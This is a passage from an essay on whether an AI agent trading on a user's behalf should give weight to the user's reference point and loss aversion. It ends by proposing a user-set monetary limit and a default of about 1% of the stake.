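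In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues' corrections removed the discrepancies between the two standard ways of measuring utility. This is good evidence that the corrections work, but it can't show that users would endorse the resulting advice. The researchers recommend corrected utilities for cases in which interactive sessions to correct the biases aren't possible, but an agent that can talk to its user can hold such sessions.

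The best reply rejects the argument's first step. Someone who sells at a loss may lose sleep over it, and the lost sleep is as much a part of the outcome as the money. If so, selling at $20 has different outcomes for users who paid different prices, and they aren't making a mistake if they choose differently.

### The case for counting felt losses

The opposite argument starts from that reply.

1. A loss from r is unpleasant, and the user has to live through it.
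2. An agent that acts for the user should count unpleasant experiences as costs.
3. The user's choices show how large these costs are.
4. The agent should therefore maximise the CPT value that it infers from those choices.

The third step is the weakest. A λ of 2.25 describes how strongly a person avoids a loss when choosing, but the loss may hurt less, or for a shorter time, than the choice suggests. Kőszegi and Rabin already suspected that people underestimate how quickly they will adapt. Probability weighting is even harder to defend as a measure of harm, since a user who treats a 1% chance as 5.5% doesn't experience the outcome more often.

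The argument also has the awkward consequence that if felt losses really harm the user, an agent helps the user by lowering r. *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (2022) finds that in a simple model of loss aversion, lowering reference points reliably improves welfare. The published version by Reck and Seibold (2026) shows that whether lowering them helps depends on the form of the gains and losses, and on whether reference dependence reflects a bias. It also finds that small increases in the normal retirement age, which serves as a reference point for German workers, improve welfare. An agent therefore can't assume that a lower r is always better for the user.

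Defenders of felt losses can answer both objections. A loss that hurts less than the user feared still hurts, so the agent should give it less weight, but not zero. They can also count bad feelings as harms without approving of deception, because a user who relies on a false forecast may turn down a good offer elsewhere, and most users would object to the false forecast if they found out.

### Letting the user decide

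Users may disagree about whether r should count, and the agent can ask. One user may see attachment to a purchase price as a weakness and want help overcoming it, while another may gladly give up some money to avoid feeling a loss. On this view, the user can best judge how much their own disappointment matters, and the agent needs only to explain the tradeoff and follow the user's answer.

When the user first sets up the account, the agent can ask for a limit, in money, on how much average return it may give up to avoid a loss that would bother them. A user with r = $30 values holding the share that moves to $25 or $15 as much as a sure $20.16. With a limit of 10 cents a share, the agent would refuse a sure $20.05 for this user but accept $20.12. With a limit of zero, it would ignore r whenever one option paid more on average.

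The main objection is that the answer may depend on r too. Someone who has just lost money may set a different limit than they would have a month earlier, and the wording of the question can also influence them. Asking before there are any gains or losses reduces the problem. The agent can also let the user change the limit at any time but wait a day before applying the change, unless the user is responding to new facts such as an unexpected bill. The delay gives a momentary reaction time to pass without binding the user permanently.

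Some users won't answer, so the agent needs a default. A reasonable limit is about 1% of the amount at stake, or 20 cents on the $20 share. This covers the 16 cents that a user with r = $30 would give up to keep the share, but only part of the $1.17 that a user with r = $20 would give up to avoid the gamble. The default favours money over the user's feelings when following those feelings would lose more than the limit, and the agent should tell the user this when it offers them the chance to change it.
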